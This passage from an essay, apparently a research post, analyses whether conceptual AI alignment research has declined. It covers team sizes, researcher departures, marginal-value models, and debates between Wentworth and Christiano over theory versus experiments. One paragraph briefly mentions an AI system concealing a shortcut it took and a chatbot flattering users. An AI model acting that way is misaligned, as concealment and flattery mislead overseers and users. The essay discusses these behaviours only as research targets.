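| Pure mathematics | 37 | 2 or fewer |
| Applied mathematics | 45 | 6.2 ± 0.9 |
| Philosophy and theology | 80 | 9.5 ± 1.5 |
| Physics | 42 | 12.7 ± 2.4 |
| Computer science | 81 | 5.6, 16.3 or 24.6 |

Computer science has three values because three different curves fit the data about equally well. This may be because the subject combines several kinds of research. Agent foundations draws on mathematics, philosophy and theoretical computer science. Resolution's team of five would be big enough for pure mathematics, slightly too small for applied mathematics, and about half the size it should be for philosophy.

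These figures are weaker evidence than the term "critical mass" suggests. Kenna and Berche describe it as the size below which a group is vulnerable to extinction, but they inferred it from quality scores at one date and didn't track whether small groups closed or stopped training successors. The pattern may also arise partly because good groups attract more staff, although Kenna and Berche argue that this isn't the main reason.

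In a later paper, *Academic research groups* (2015), Berche, Holovatch and colleagues reject the idea that good research is impossible below a certain group size. They note that several citation analyses found no such threshold, and that a brilliant mathematician can still spend years working alone on a deep problem. A theory group of five can therefore do excellent research, but the assessment data don't show whether it can also train the next generation of researchers.

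The same results are a reason not to put everyone in one group. If theory-led alignment research resembles applied mathematics, the benefit of extra colleagues starts to level off at about 13 people. Resolution already has nearly 30 staff, though it divides them into teams. Helping a second group grow from 6 to 12 people might therefore improve the field's research more than adding six people to Resolution.

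### What happens when leading researchers go?

A specialty can recover from losing its leaders if enough outsiders want to enter it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They compared each scientist's subfields with similar ones whose leading scientist had survived.

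After a leading scientist died, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while people who had never worked with the scientist published 8.6% more. Within five years, the outsiders' extra papers had fully offset the decline. These papers were unusually likely to be highly cited and drew on different earlier work. Azoulay and his co-authors think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leading figure. They also found some evidence that fewer outsiders entered the subfield when the remaining researchers were a close-knit group.

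This is a reason for optimism about new approaches to alignment, but agent foundations may not recover in the same way. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields organised differently from the life sciences, such as pure mathematics, where teams are very small. The life sciences also had no shortage of potential entrants, since US medical schools alone had more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015. And the closure of a field's best-known team might suggest that the subject is hopeless, which a scientist's death doesn't.

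Students may suffer more than established researchers when senior people leave. In *Quality Matters* (2010), Waldinger studied people who earned mathematics doctorates in Germany between 1923 and 1938. The Nazi government dismissed 18.3% of the country's mathematics professors in 1933 and 1934. Some departments lost more than half their staff and others lost nobody, so Waldinger could separate the effect of good teachers from the tendency of good students to seek them out.

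A one-standard-deviation difference in the quality of a student's department changed the chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points and the chance of becoming a full professor by 10. But *Peer Effects in Science*, which also uses the dismissals, reports that the quality of a professor's department didn't affect their productivity, although the quality of their co-authors did.

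Agent foundations may follow the same pattern. Demski could continue his research after MIRI let him go because he already had a programme and knew the people he wanted to work with, but someone who wanted to enter the subject that summer had neither. If fewer good newcomers started in 2024 and 2025, the shortage will show up only around 2030, when people who started in those years would be expected to have become mentors.

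### Is there enough time for theory to matter?

If superintelligence arrives in three years, someone who needs two years to learn agent foundations will have one year left to contribute. This is a strong objection to training beginners but a weaker one to keeping experienced theorists, who can start on a problem today and can judge proofs and definitions that AI produces.

Forecasts may also be wrong, or governments may agree to halt AI development, so keeping a small group of theorists could be worthwhile even if it will probably never be needed. Economists call this option value. If experimental methods failed in a way that everybody noticed, and developers stopped to look for something better, an existing group could expand at once, while a field that had disbanded would first have to relearn its subject.

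The existing group's head start matters only for halts of a certain length. Suppose the group needs eight more years to produce a usable theory, and a disbanded field would need thirteen. Keeping the group then changes the outcome only if the halt lasts between eight and thirteen years. Outside that range, either both would finish in time or neither would.

Suppose, as a rough estimate, that there is a 10% chance that experimental methods fail visibly and developers stop, a 30% chance that the halt then lasts between eight and thirteen years, and a 20% chance that the theory works. Keeping the group would then improve the chance of avoiding disaster by 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.006, or 0.6 percentage points. Ten researchers at $400,000 each a year would cost $40 million over ten years. To do as well per dollar, the $1.8 billion that funders expect to spend on AI safety in 2026 would have to reduce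 the risk by 27 percentage points.

All three probabilities are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. If each is three times too high, the $1.8 billion would have to reduce the risk by only one percentage point, and the case for keeping the group is no longer obvious. The argument also assumes that people notice the failure in time, and the option is worthless if the first clear sign is a disaster.

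Better AI could weaken the argument too. If it let newcomers learn the subject in one year instead of five, the head start would matter only for halts of eight to nine years. But if AI also cut the research from eight years to two, theory would be more useful under short timelines.

### Would theorists do more good in policy?

Some theorists may well do more good outside research. Someone who can explain to a regulator why a safety test might stop working on more capable models could achieve more in a year that way than by proving another modest theorem. Good policy could also delay superintelligence, which would help every kind of alignment research.

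But a delay helps theory only if somebody is left to work on it, so it would be odd to move every theorist into policy. A particular move makes more sense when the job requires a deep understanding of alignment, because the person still uses what they know. If any good policy graduate could do the job, the field loses scarce expertise that the job doesn't need.

People can also come back, as Christiano did. A theorist who moves to a government institute and keeps reading the literature remains able to return to research for at least a few years.

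### Keeping people and their knowledge

Paying existing researchers to stay is probably the cheapest remedy when they are leaving for lack of money. In the version of the model where newcomers need three years of experience, producing one new mentor takes about 2.4 trainees and five and a half years of their combined time. Covering an experienced person's salary for six months between grants costs far less. The best evidence on whether to do this would come from asking the people who left what would have kept them. If most of them say they no longer believed in the research, higher pay won't help much.

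Writing down unfinished work makes more sense when researchers have already decided to leave. The most useful notes would probably cover failed definitions and the counterexamples that refuted them. At $400,000 a year per person, three months of writing costs $100,000 each. MIRI could also release more of the research it kept private.

Before paying for more notes, a funder could test the existing ones by giving them to several newcomers who have never met the author and asking them to explain why an approach failed and what they would try next. If the newcomers can't, the notes leave out the important knowledge, and the money would be better spent on having departing and new researchers work together for a few months.

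Training is the right choice if experienced people have time to supervise and the trainees can expect jobs afterwards. The losses after the US military cuts suggest that early-career people leave when funding is cut, so adding courses without adding jobs could lead more people to leave. Waldinger's results suggest that trainees do better in places with strong researchers, so it matters where a funder sends them. A funder should look at how many trainees are still doing theory three years later, and whether any have begun to supervise others.

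### The case for winding down

Sometimes the best choice is to end a programme deliberately. People who can do good work in agent foundations could often do good work on debate or learning theory, where their results might reach real systems sooner. A programme that continues mainly because people would be sad to lose it also draws young researchers into a subject with few jobs. If a programme ends, much of the value of being able to resume the work later may survive if its former members stay in touch and leave good notes.

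Short timelines would strengthen this case, especially if a halt looked unlikely. So would evidence that other researchers had found easier ways to answer the same questions, or that nobody outside agent foundations had used its recent results. (The lack of users is weaker evidence for a young theory, since applications can take decades.)

A planned ending would also do less damage than a sudden one. The organisation could give researchers a year to finish their papers and publish a list of open problems. It should say exactly why it is stopping, so that outsiders don't mistake a shortage of time for proof that the approach can't work. It could also pay one or two people part time to answer questions from anyone who takes up the subject later.

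Resolution's agent foundations team is a fairly good test, because its members have secure jobs and considerable control over their research. If most of them have chosen other problems by 2028, the case for winding down conceptual alignment research will be much stronger, unless they moved only because Resolution needed them for urgent work on current models.

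## What follows if only the share fell?

If the number of conceptual researchers held steady while the rest of the field grew, the field has not lost any mentors or its last expert on any problem. But the value of adding one more conceptual researcher could still have changed, because it may depend on how many other people are in the field and what they do.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the number of conceptual researchers, *C*, stays at 60 while the number of other technical researchers, *E*, grows from 240 to 540. Conceptual work's share then falls from 20% to 10%. A funder with money for one more salary cares about marginal value, the value that one more researcher adds.

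### One more theorist among 300 or 600 researchers

Two kinds of work are independent if neither affects what the other is worth. In an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed that research tends to have logarithmic returns, so that each doubling of resources adds about the same benefit. Going from 30 researchers to 60 would then help as much as going from 60 to 120. If this holds for both kinds of work, the total value is

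*V* = *a* ln *C* + *b* ln *E*,

where ln is the natural logarithm and *a* and *b* are the importance of each kind. One more conceptual researcher adds about *a*/*C*, which is *a*/60 before and after. *E* doesn't appear in it, so 300 new experimenters make no difference to what a theorist is worth.

If *C* had dropped to 30, the value of adding one theorist would have doubled under a logarithmic curve. Cotton-Barratt mentions evidence that young fields follow a square root instead, in which case the value would have risen by 41%. With *C* constant, the value would not change under either curve.

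If the two kinds of work are substitutes, meaning that either can solve the same problems, their total value is ln(*C* + *E*), and one more person of either kind adds about 1/(*C* + *E*). That falls from 1/300 to 1/600, so a new theorist adds half as much value as before. Twice as many people are working through the same list of problems, and they have already solved the easier ones.

Complements make each other more productive. Suppose the total value is *C*^0.3 × *E*^0.7. One more conceptual researcher then adds about

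0.3 × (*E*/*C*)^0.7.

The number of other researchers per conceptual researcher has risen from 4 to 9, so this value rises from 0.79 to 1.40, about 76%. More experimenters produce more results that need explaining, and more people could use a good theory, but the same 60 theorists have to supply it. In this formula, a field with no theorists would achieve nothing, however many experimenters it had.

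| Relationship | Value of one more conceptual researcher | Value of one more other researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | No change | −56% |
| Substitutes | −50% | −50% |
| Complements | +76% | −22% |

A funder choosing between a theorist and an experimenter has to look at both columns. If the two kinds of work are independent, a theorist is worth the same as before and an experimenter is worth less than half as much, so the theorist has become 2.25 times as valuable relative to the experimenter. The complements formula gives the same factor, because the theorist's value rises and the experimenter's falls. The funder therefore has a new reason to prefer the theorist unless the two kinds of work are substitutes.

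A theorist who is thinking of moving into policy needs only the first column, plus some idea of what they could achieve in policy.

### Which relationship fits alignment?

A commenter on *PSA* suggested judging how much a technology owes to theory and how much to experiment by asking whether people could still have built it if one of the two had been arbitrarily expensive. The commenter thought engineers could have built stealth aircraft and atomic bombs with very few experiments, at perhaps 10 to 100 times the cost, but that no realistic budget would have been enough without theory. Someone else objected that the bomb's designers needed measurements that nobody could derive from first principles. If both are right, theory and experiment were not substitutes, because neither would have been enough on its own.

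Under this test, conceptual and empirical work on debate look like complements. Theorists can prove that honesty is the best strategy for a perfect debater, but it takes experiments to find out whether real models learn to be honest. Safety cases are similar. A company can double the number of tests it runs, but somebody still has to work out what passing them would show.

Agent foundations looks mostly independent of language model research for now. Someone trying to prove that a self-modifying agent keeps its goals gets little help from 300 more people probing language models, and gives them little help in return.

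Theory and experiments can also substitute for each other. If a model fails at a task one time in ten, researchers can learn this by running it a few hundred times, and a theory that predicts the failure rate adds very little. But if it fails one time in a million, they would need about a million runs to see a single failure, and a good theory might take less work. ARC's methods could therefore be a substitute for experiments on common failures and nearly necessary for studying rare ones.

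Much theory-led research therefore seems best described as a complement, and agent foundations as independent. The 76% is only an illustration, though, because nobody has measured the exponents.

The logarithmic formula also depends on assumptions that some theorists reject. Cotton-Barratt assumes that a field has many different problems, that their difficulty varies enormously, that harder problems aren't systematically more valuable, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the next best. John Wentworth, who studies natural abstractions, thinks research fields nearly always have a big central problem, unless somebody has already solved it. In an exchange under *So You Want To Make Marginal Progress*, he says the current approach to AI safety will obviously give way to a new one before superintelligence, and that progress on its subproblems probably won't carry over.

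If Wentworth is right, the value of conceptual work is close to all or nothing. Suppose each of 60 theorists independently has a 1% chance of solving the central problem. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^60, about 45%, and one more theorist adds about half a percentage point. Both figures are the same whether there are 240 other researchers or 540, so even on this view a fall in the theorists' share does no direct harm.

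AI could change the relationship between conceptual and experimental work. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that AI can most safely take over research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, and that this research could then help automate conceptual work. His essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* also distinguishes research that is easy to evaluate from research that isn't. If AI tripled the effective number of experimenters before it helped theorists much, the complements formula implies that the value of a theorist would more than double. But once AI could do good conceptual research as well, it would substitute for human theorists, and an additional one would be worth much less.

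### What newcomers hear about

The formulas leave out how people enter the field, where the share can matter by itself. Many people first learn about AI safety through BlueDot Impact's online courses. Its *AI Alignment (2023)* course had a unit on agent foundations, but a later version dropped it, according to a comment on *How educational courses help build fields*. The commenter was tempted to set up a separate course for conceptual alignment. BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety* page says it has trained over 10,000 people since 2022. Not all of them took the alignment course, but one decision about a syllabus can still determine whether thousands of people hear about a problem.

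If nine jobs in ten are experimental, a course designer who wants to prepare students for the jobs that exist could reasonably leave out a unit on decision theory.

A smaller share doesn't necessarily mean fewer new theorists. Suppose the field grows from 300 researchers to 600 while the number doing conceptual work stays at 60, and the number of people entering the field each year grows from 100 to 200. If newcomers choose topics in proportion to the number of people already working on them, 20 a year choose conceptual work both before and after the growth.

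The result is different if newcomers are drawn to whatever looks mainstream. Suppose the chance of choosing a kind of work is proportional to the square of its share. With a 20% share, conceptual work attracts 0.04/(0.04 + 0.64), or about 6% of newcomers. With a 10% share, it attracts about 1%. The number of new theorists then falls from about six a year to two or three, even though twice as many people are entering the field. A drop in share could therefore reduce the total number of theorists several years later, when there are too few newcomers to replace those who leave.

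The supply of mentors probably strengthens this effect. A training programme that picks its mentors from the whole field will offer half as many conceptual projects per trainee as before, and a trainee who can't find a mentor for a conceptual project will usually do an experimental one. Iliad's courses partly remedy this, but only for people who already know they want to do mathematical work.

Reviewing depends on the share even more directly. If three reviewers for a conference paper are drawn at random from the field, the chance that at least two do conceptual work is about 10% when its share is 20%, and about 3% when its share is 10%. Editors try to match reviewers to papers, so the real effect is smaller, but someone also has to decide which papers are interesting enough to highlight or reward. A separate journal would solve much of this problem, but it would make conceptual work less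 visible to the rest of the field.

Funders also learn what a normal project looks like from the applications they see. If most applicants can show a result after six months, a theorist who asks for three years looks like a bad risk. Some funders have simply preferred experiments. Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, once wrote that she tended to be more excited about alignment researchers who ran machine-learning experiments than about theorists, provided they shared her view of the problem. She was sceptical of most theory she had seen apart from ARC's, and noted that she had a massive conflict of interest there because she was married to its founder. She also thought there was much less good experimental work than there could have been.

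A large share of conceptual work can also distort a field. In 2023, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* complained about theory with little connection to real models and estimated that OpenAI's scalable alignment team had about seven people. If newcomers in those years heard mostly about decision theory, some good experimenters may never have joined the field.

### Wentworth's argument about easy problems

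Wentworth gives a more pessimistic explanation of why the share fell. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, published in December 2024, he argues that the field selects for people who work on easy problems, whether or not those are the right ones. He compares most AI safety researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

Wentworth gives the example of two new researchers, Alice and Bob, who each get a few months to try something. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows even if its answers could fool the people checking them. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate. He produces some small but tangible results, feels he is making progress, and carries on with his funders' support.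 Wentworth thinks Bob hasn't made progress on anything likely to decide whether alignment succeeds, but that is much harder to measure than whether he has produced something.

This kind of selection can change a field quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 newcomers choose hard problems and 50 choose easy ones. After a year, 10% of the first group and 80% of the second have something to show, and everyone else leaves. That leaves 5 people on hard problems and 40 on easy ones. The share on hard problems has fallen from 50% to 11%, although newcomers had no preference for easy problems and no funder acted unreasonably.

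Wentworth thinks two other things make it worse. AI companies tend to adopt whichever view of safety is most compatible with building AI quickly. Individual researchers also avoid hard problems when they see no obvious place to start, and then find a reason to work on easier versions. He blames recruitment for much of this. By his account, most people came through student groups and didn't know enough mathematics or physics to see where to start. He would rather recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc and let them form a mostly separate community.

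The argument doesn't show that the fall in conceptual work's share was a mistake. Wentworth says that the easy problems could be the right ones under his model, and that he is assuming most of the field works on the wrong things. He links to earlier pieces that argue for that assumption rather than defending it in the post.

It is also more an argument about hard problems than about conceptual work. Bob's topic, debate, has a large theoretical part, and Wentworth says he doesn't think only theorists make progress on hard problems. If he is right, selection should favour easy problems within theory too. Conceptual work could regain its 20% share entirely through theorists who prove modest theorems about convenient models, which wouldn't address Wentworth's concern.

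### What other researchers replied

Several people thought Wentworth was too quick to dismiss Bob. One commenter argued that the theoretical objections to debate and to eliciting latent knowledge don't rule out a patchwork solution, and that people may give up on gradual improvement at the first difficulty. Another compared Wentworth to the old-school researchers in language processing and computer vision who insisted that neural networks were only imitating language superficially, while the networks kept getting better. When this second critic pressed him, Wentworth made an exception for interpretability. He wrote that it might plausibly be on track to deal with the core problems if the field had about ten times as much time as it seems to have.

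There is also evidence against his account of recruitment. Someone from MATS, the training programme, replied that only about a fifth of the participants in its last four or so rounds were undergraduates. Student groups were the sixth-largest of the main sources of applicants, behind personal recommendations, posts on X, an introductory course and two websites. MATS is only one programme, but it is a large one, and its figures don't fit a field that gets most of its people from student clubs.

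The most interesting objection was that people can also stay with a hard problem for too long. The commenter guessed that this had historically done as much damage as working on easy ones, and noted that theorists disagree about what the hard parts of alignment are, so most of them must be wrong about at least some of it. A theorist who persists may spend ten years on something that turns out not to matter. On this view, Alice was right to leave, and the field's main loss is that she probably never wrote down what she had learned.

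That loss is easy to reduce. Other commenters wanted people to publish their failures, so that the next researcher like Alice could start where the last one stopped. Someone at MATS wanted longer grants with no conditions, so that some trainees could explore for a year or two before they had to produce anything. Both proposals would weaken the selection Wentworth describes, and people could support either one without agreeing with him about which problems are hard.

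### The case for incremental work

Researchers may also have moved towards experiments because experiments became more useful. In the discussion of *PSA*, Christiano argued that more incremental work naturally looks more exciting as AI improves, because the problems people meet in practice get closer to the ones they were worried about all along. A system that does weeks of research and conceals a shortcut it took would be a much better stand-in for a superintelligence than a 2022 chatbot that flattered its users.

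He also expects incremental work to remain useful for later systems. Methods for supervising AI on difficult tasks, or for understanding how training generalises, could be enough to align the first slightly superhuman systems, which could then help align the next ones. The methods therefore don't have to work at every level of capability. He thinks better measurement and scientific understanding could plausibly be most of what matters.

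Christiano isn't changing his views to fit the fashion. He quoted something he wrote ten years earlier, which said that alignment research should probably focus mainly on AI built with roughly the methods then available. He also runs a theory group, so he has no obvious motive to praise other people's incremental work.

His argument is simple in the independent case. A funder who can choose both *C* and *E* gets the most value from a fixed total when conceptual work's share is *a*/(*a* + *b*). A share of 20% is right if experimental work is four times as important as conceptual work. If experimental work has become nine times as important because today's models are better evidence about dangerous ones, the right share is 10%, and the whole fall in the example would be a correct response.

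People who distrust this argument mostly worry that the experiments will stop being safe. One commenter wrote that empirical work on aligning superintelligence requires building the thing that kills us. Others replied that technology often comes before theory: people canned food about 50 years before germ theory and built steam engines about a century before thermodynamics. The best reply was that theory helps you get something right the first time. A cook who doesn't know about germs may spoil many cans before thinking to boil them, though a few spoiled cans are tolerable.

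Christiano accepts part of this. He takes seriously the chance that existing methods will fail, and he thinks machine-learning researchers, policymakers and the effective altruism community (a movement that supplies much of the field's money and people) predictably underrate foundational work. He does have a stake in this claim, because ARC does that kind of work. But his position is consistent, since experimental work can deserve a growing share of the field while conceptual work still gets less than it should.

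### Why a quota is the wrong target

A rule that conceptual work should always make up 20% of the field would have required 75 more theorists in the example, only because other people hired 300 experimenters. To justify the rule, funders would need a reason to think that conceptual work is still a quarter as important as everything else. The old share isn't such a reason, because it depended on who happened to be in the field at the time. People could also meet a quota easily by relabelling projects, and if the companies laid off half their safety staff, funders following the rule would have to cut theory too.

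A target for the number of conceptual researchers can be justified without reference to the size of the field. If conceptual research needs a certain number of people to train successors, or two groups large enough to check each other's work, that need doesn't change when a company hires more experimenters.

A list of problems is better still, because 60 people can be spread very unevenly. Suppose 12 conceptual problems seem important, and each should have at least 3 full-time researchers, for a total of 36. If 54 of the 60 people work on four popular problems, only 6 are left for the other eight, which is at least 18 too few. Hiring 75 more theorists for the popular problems would restore the 20% share but leave the other eight as understaffed as before.

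Soares once took a single problem, that an AI's abilities may suddenly extend far beyond its training while its alignment doesn't, and asked whether various research plans would help with it. He concluded that the field was basically not working on this problem. He thought plans for truthful AI assumed that somebody had already solved it, and that Drexler's plan for separate AI services tried to avoid it. He credited Wentworth's work on natural abstractions with addressing it, but doubted that the work would succeed. He wanted more interpretability research, but thought its goals were too modest.

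His essay also shows how much such a list depends on who writes it. He warned that he had probably misunderstood some of the plans, and someone who doesn't expect a sudden jump in abilities would give his problem less weight or leave it off. A funder should therefore ask several researchers who disagree for their lists, and start with problems that appear on more than one list and that almost nobody is working on. Corrigibility would be sensible to check, since Resolution's agent foundations team hasn't named it among its current projects.

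The effects on newcomers call for different measures, most of which require few resources. An introductory course can spend one session on conceptual problems without suggesting that there are many jobs working on them. A training programme can reserve a few places for conceptual mentors even when few trainees ask for them, and a grantmaker can send theory applications to people who know the subject. These are quotas of a kind, but they reserve a little attention rather than a fifth of the field. The organisers can drop them if the trainees who try conceptual work keep deciding, like Alice, that they would be more useful elsewhere.
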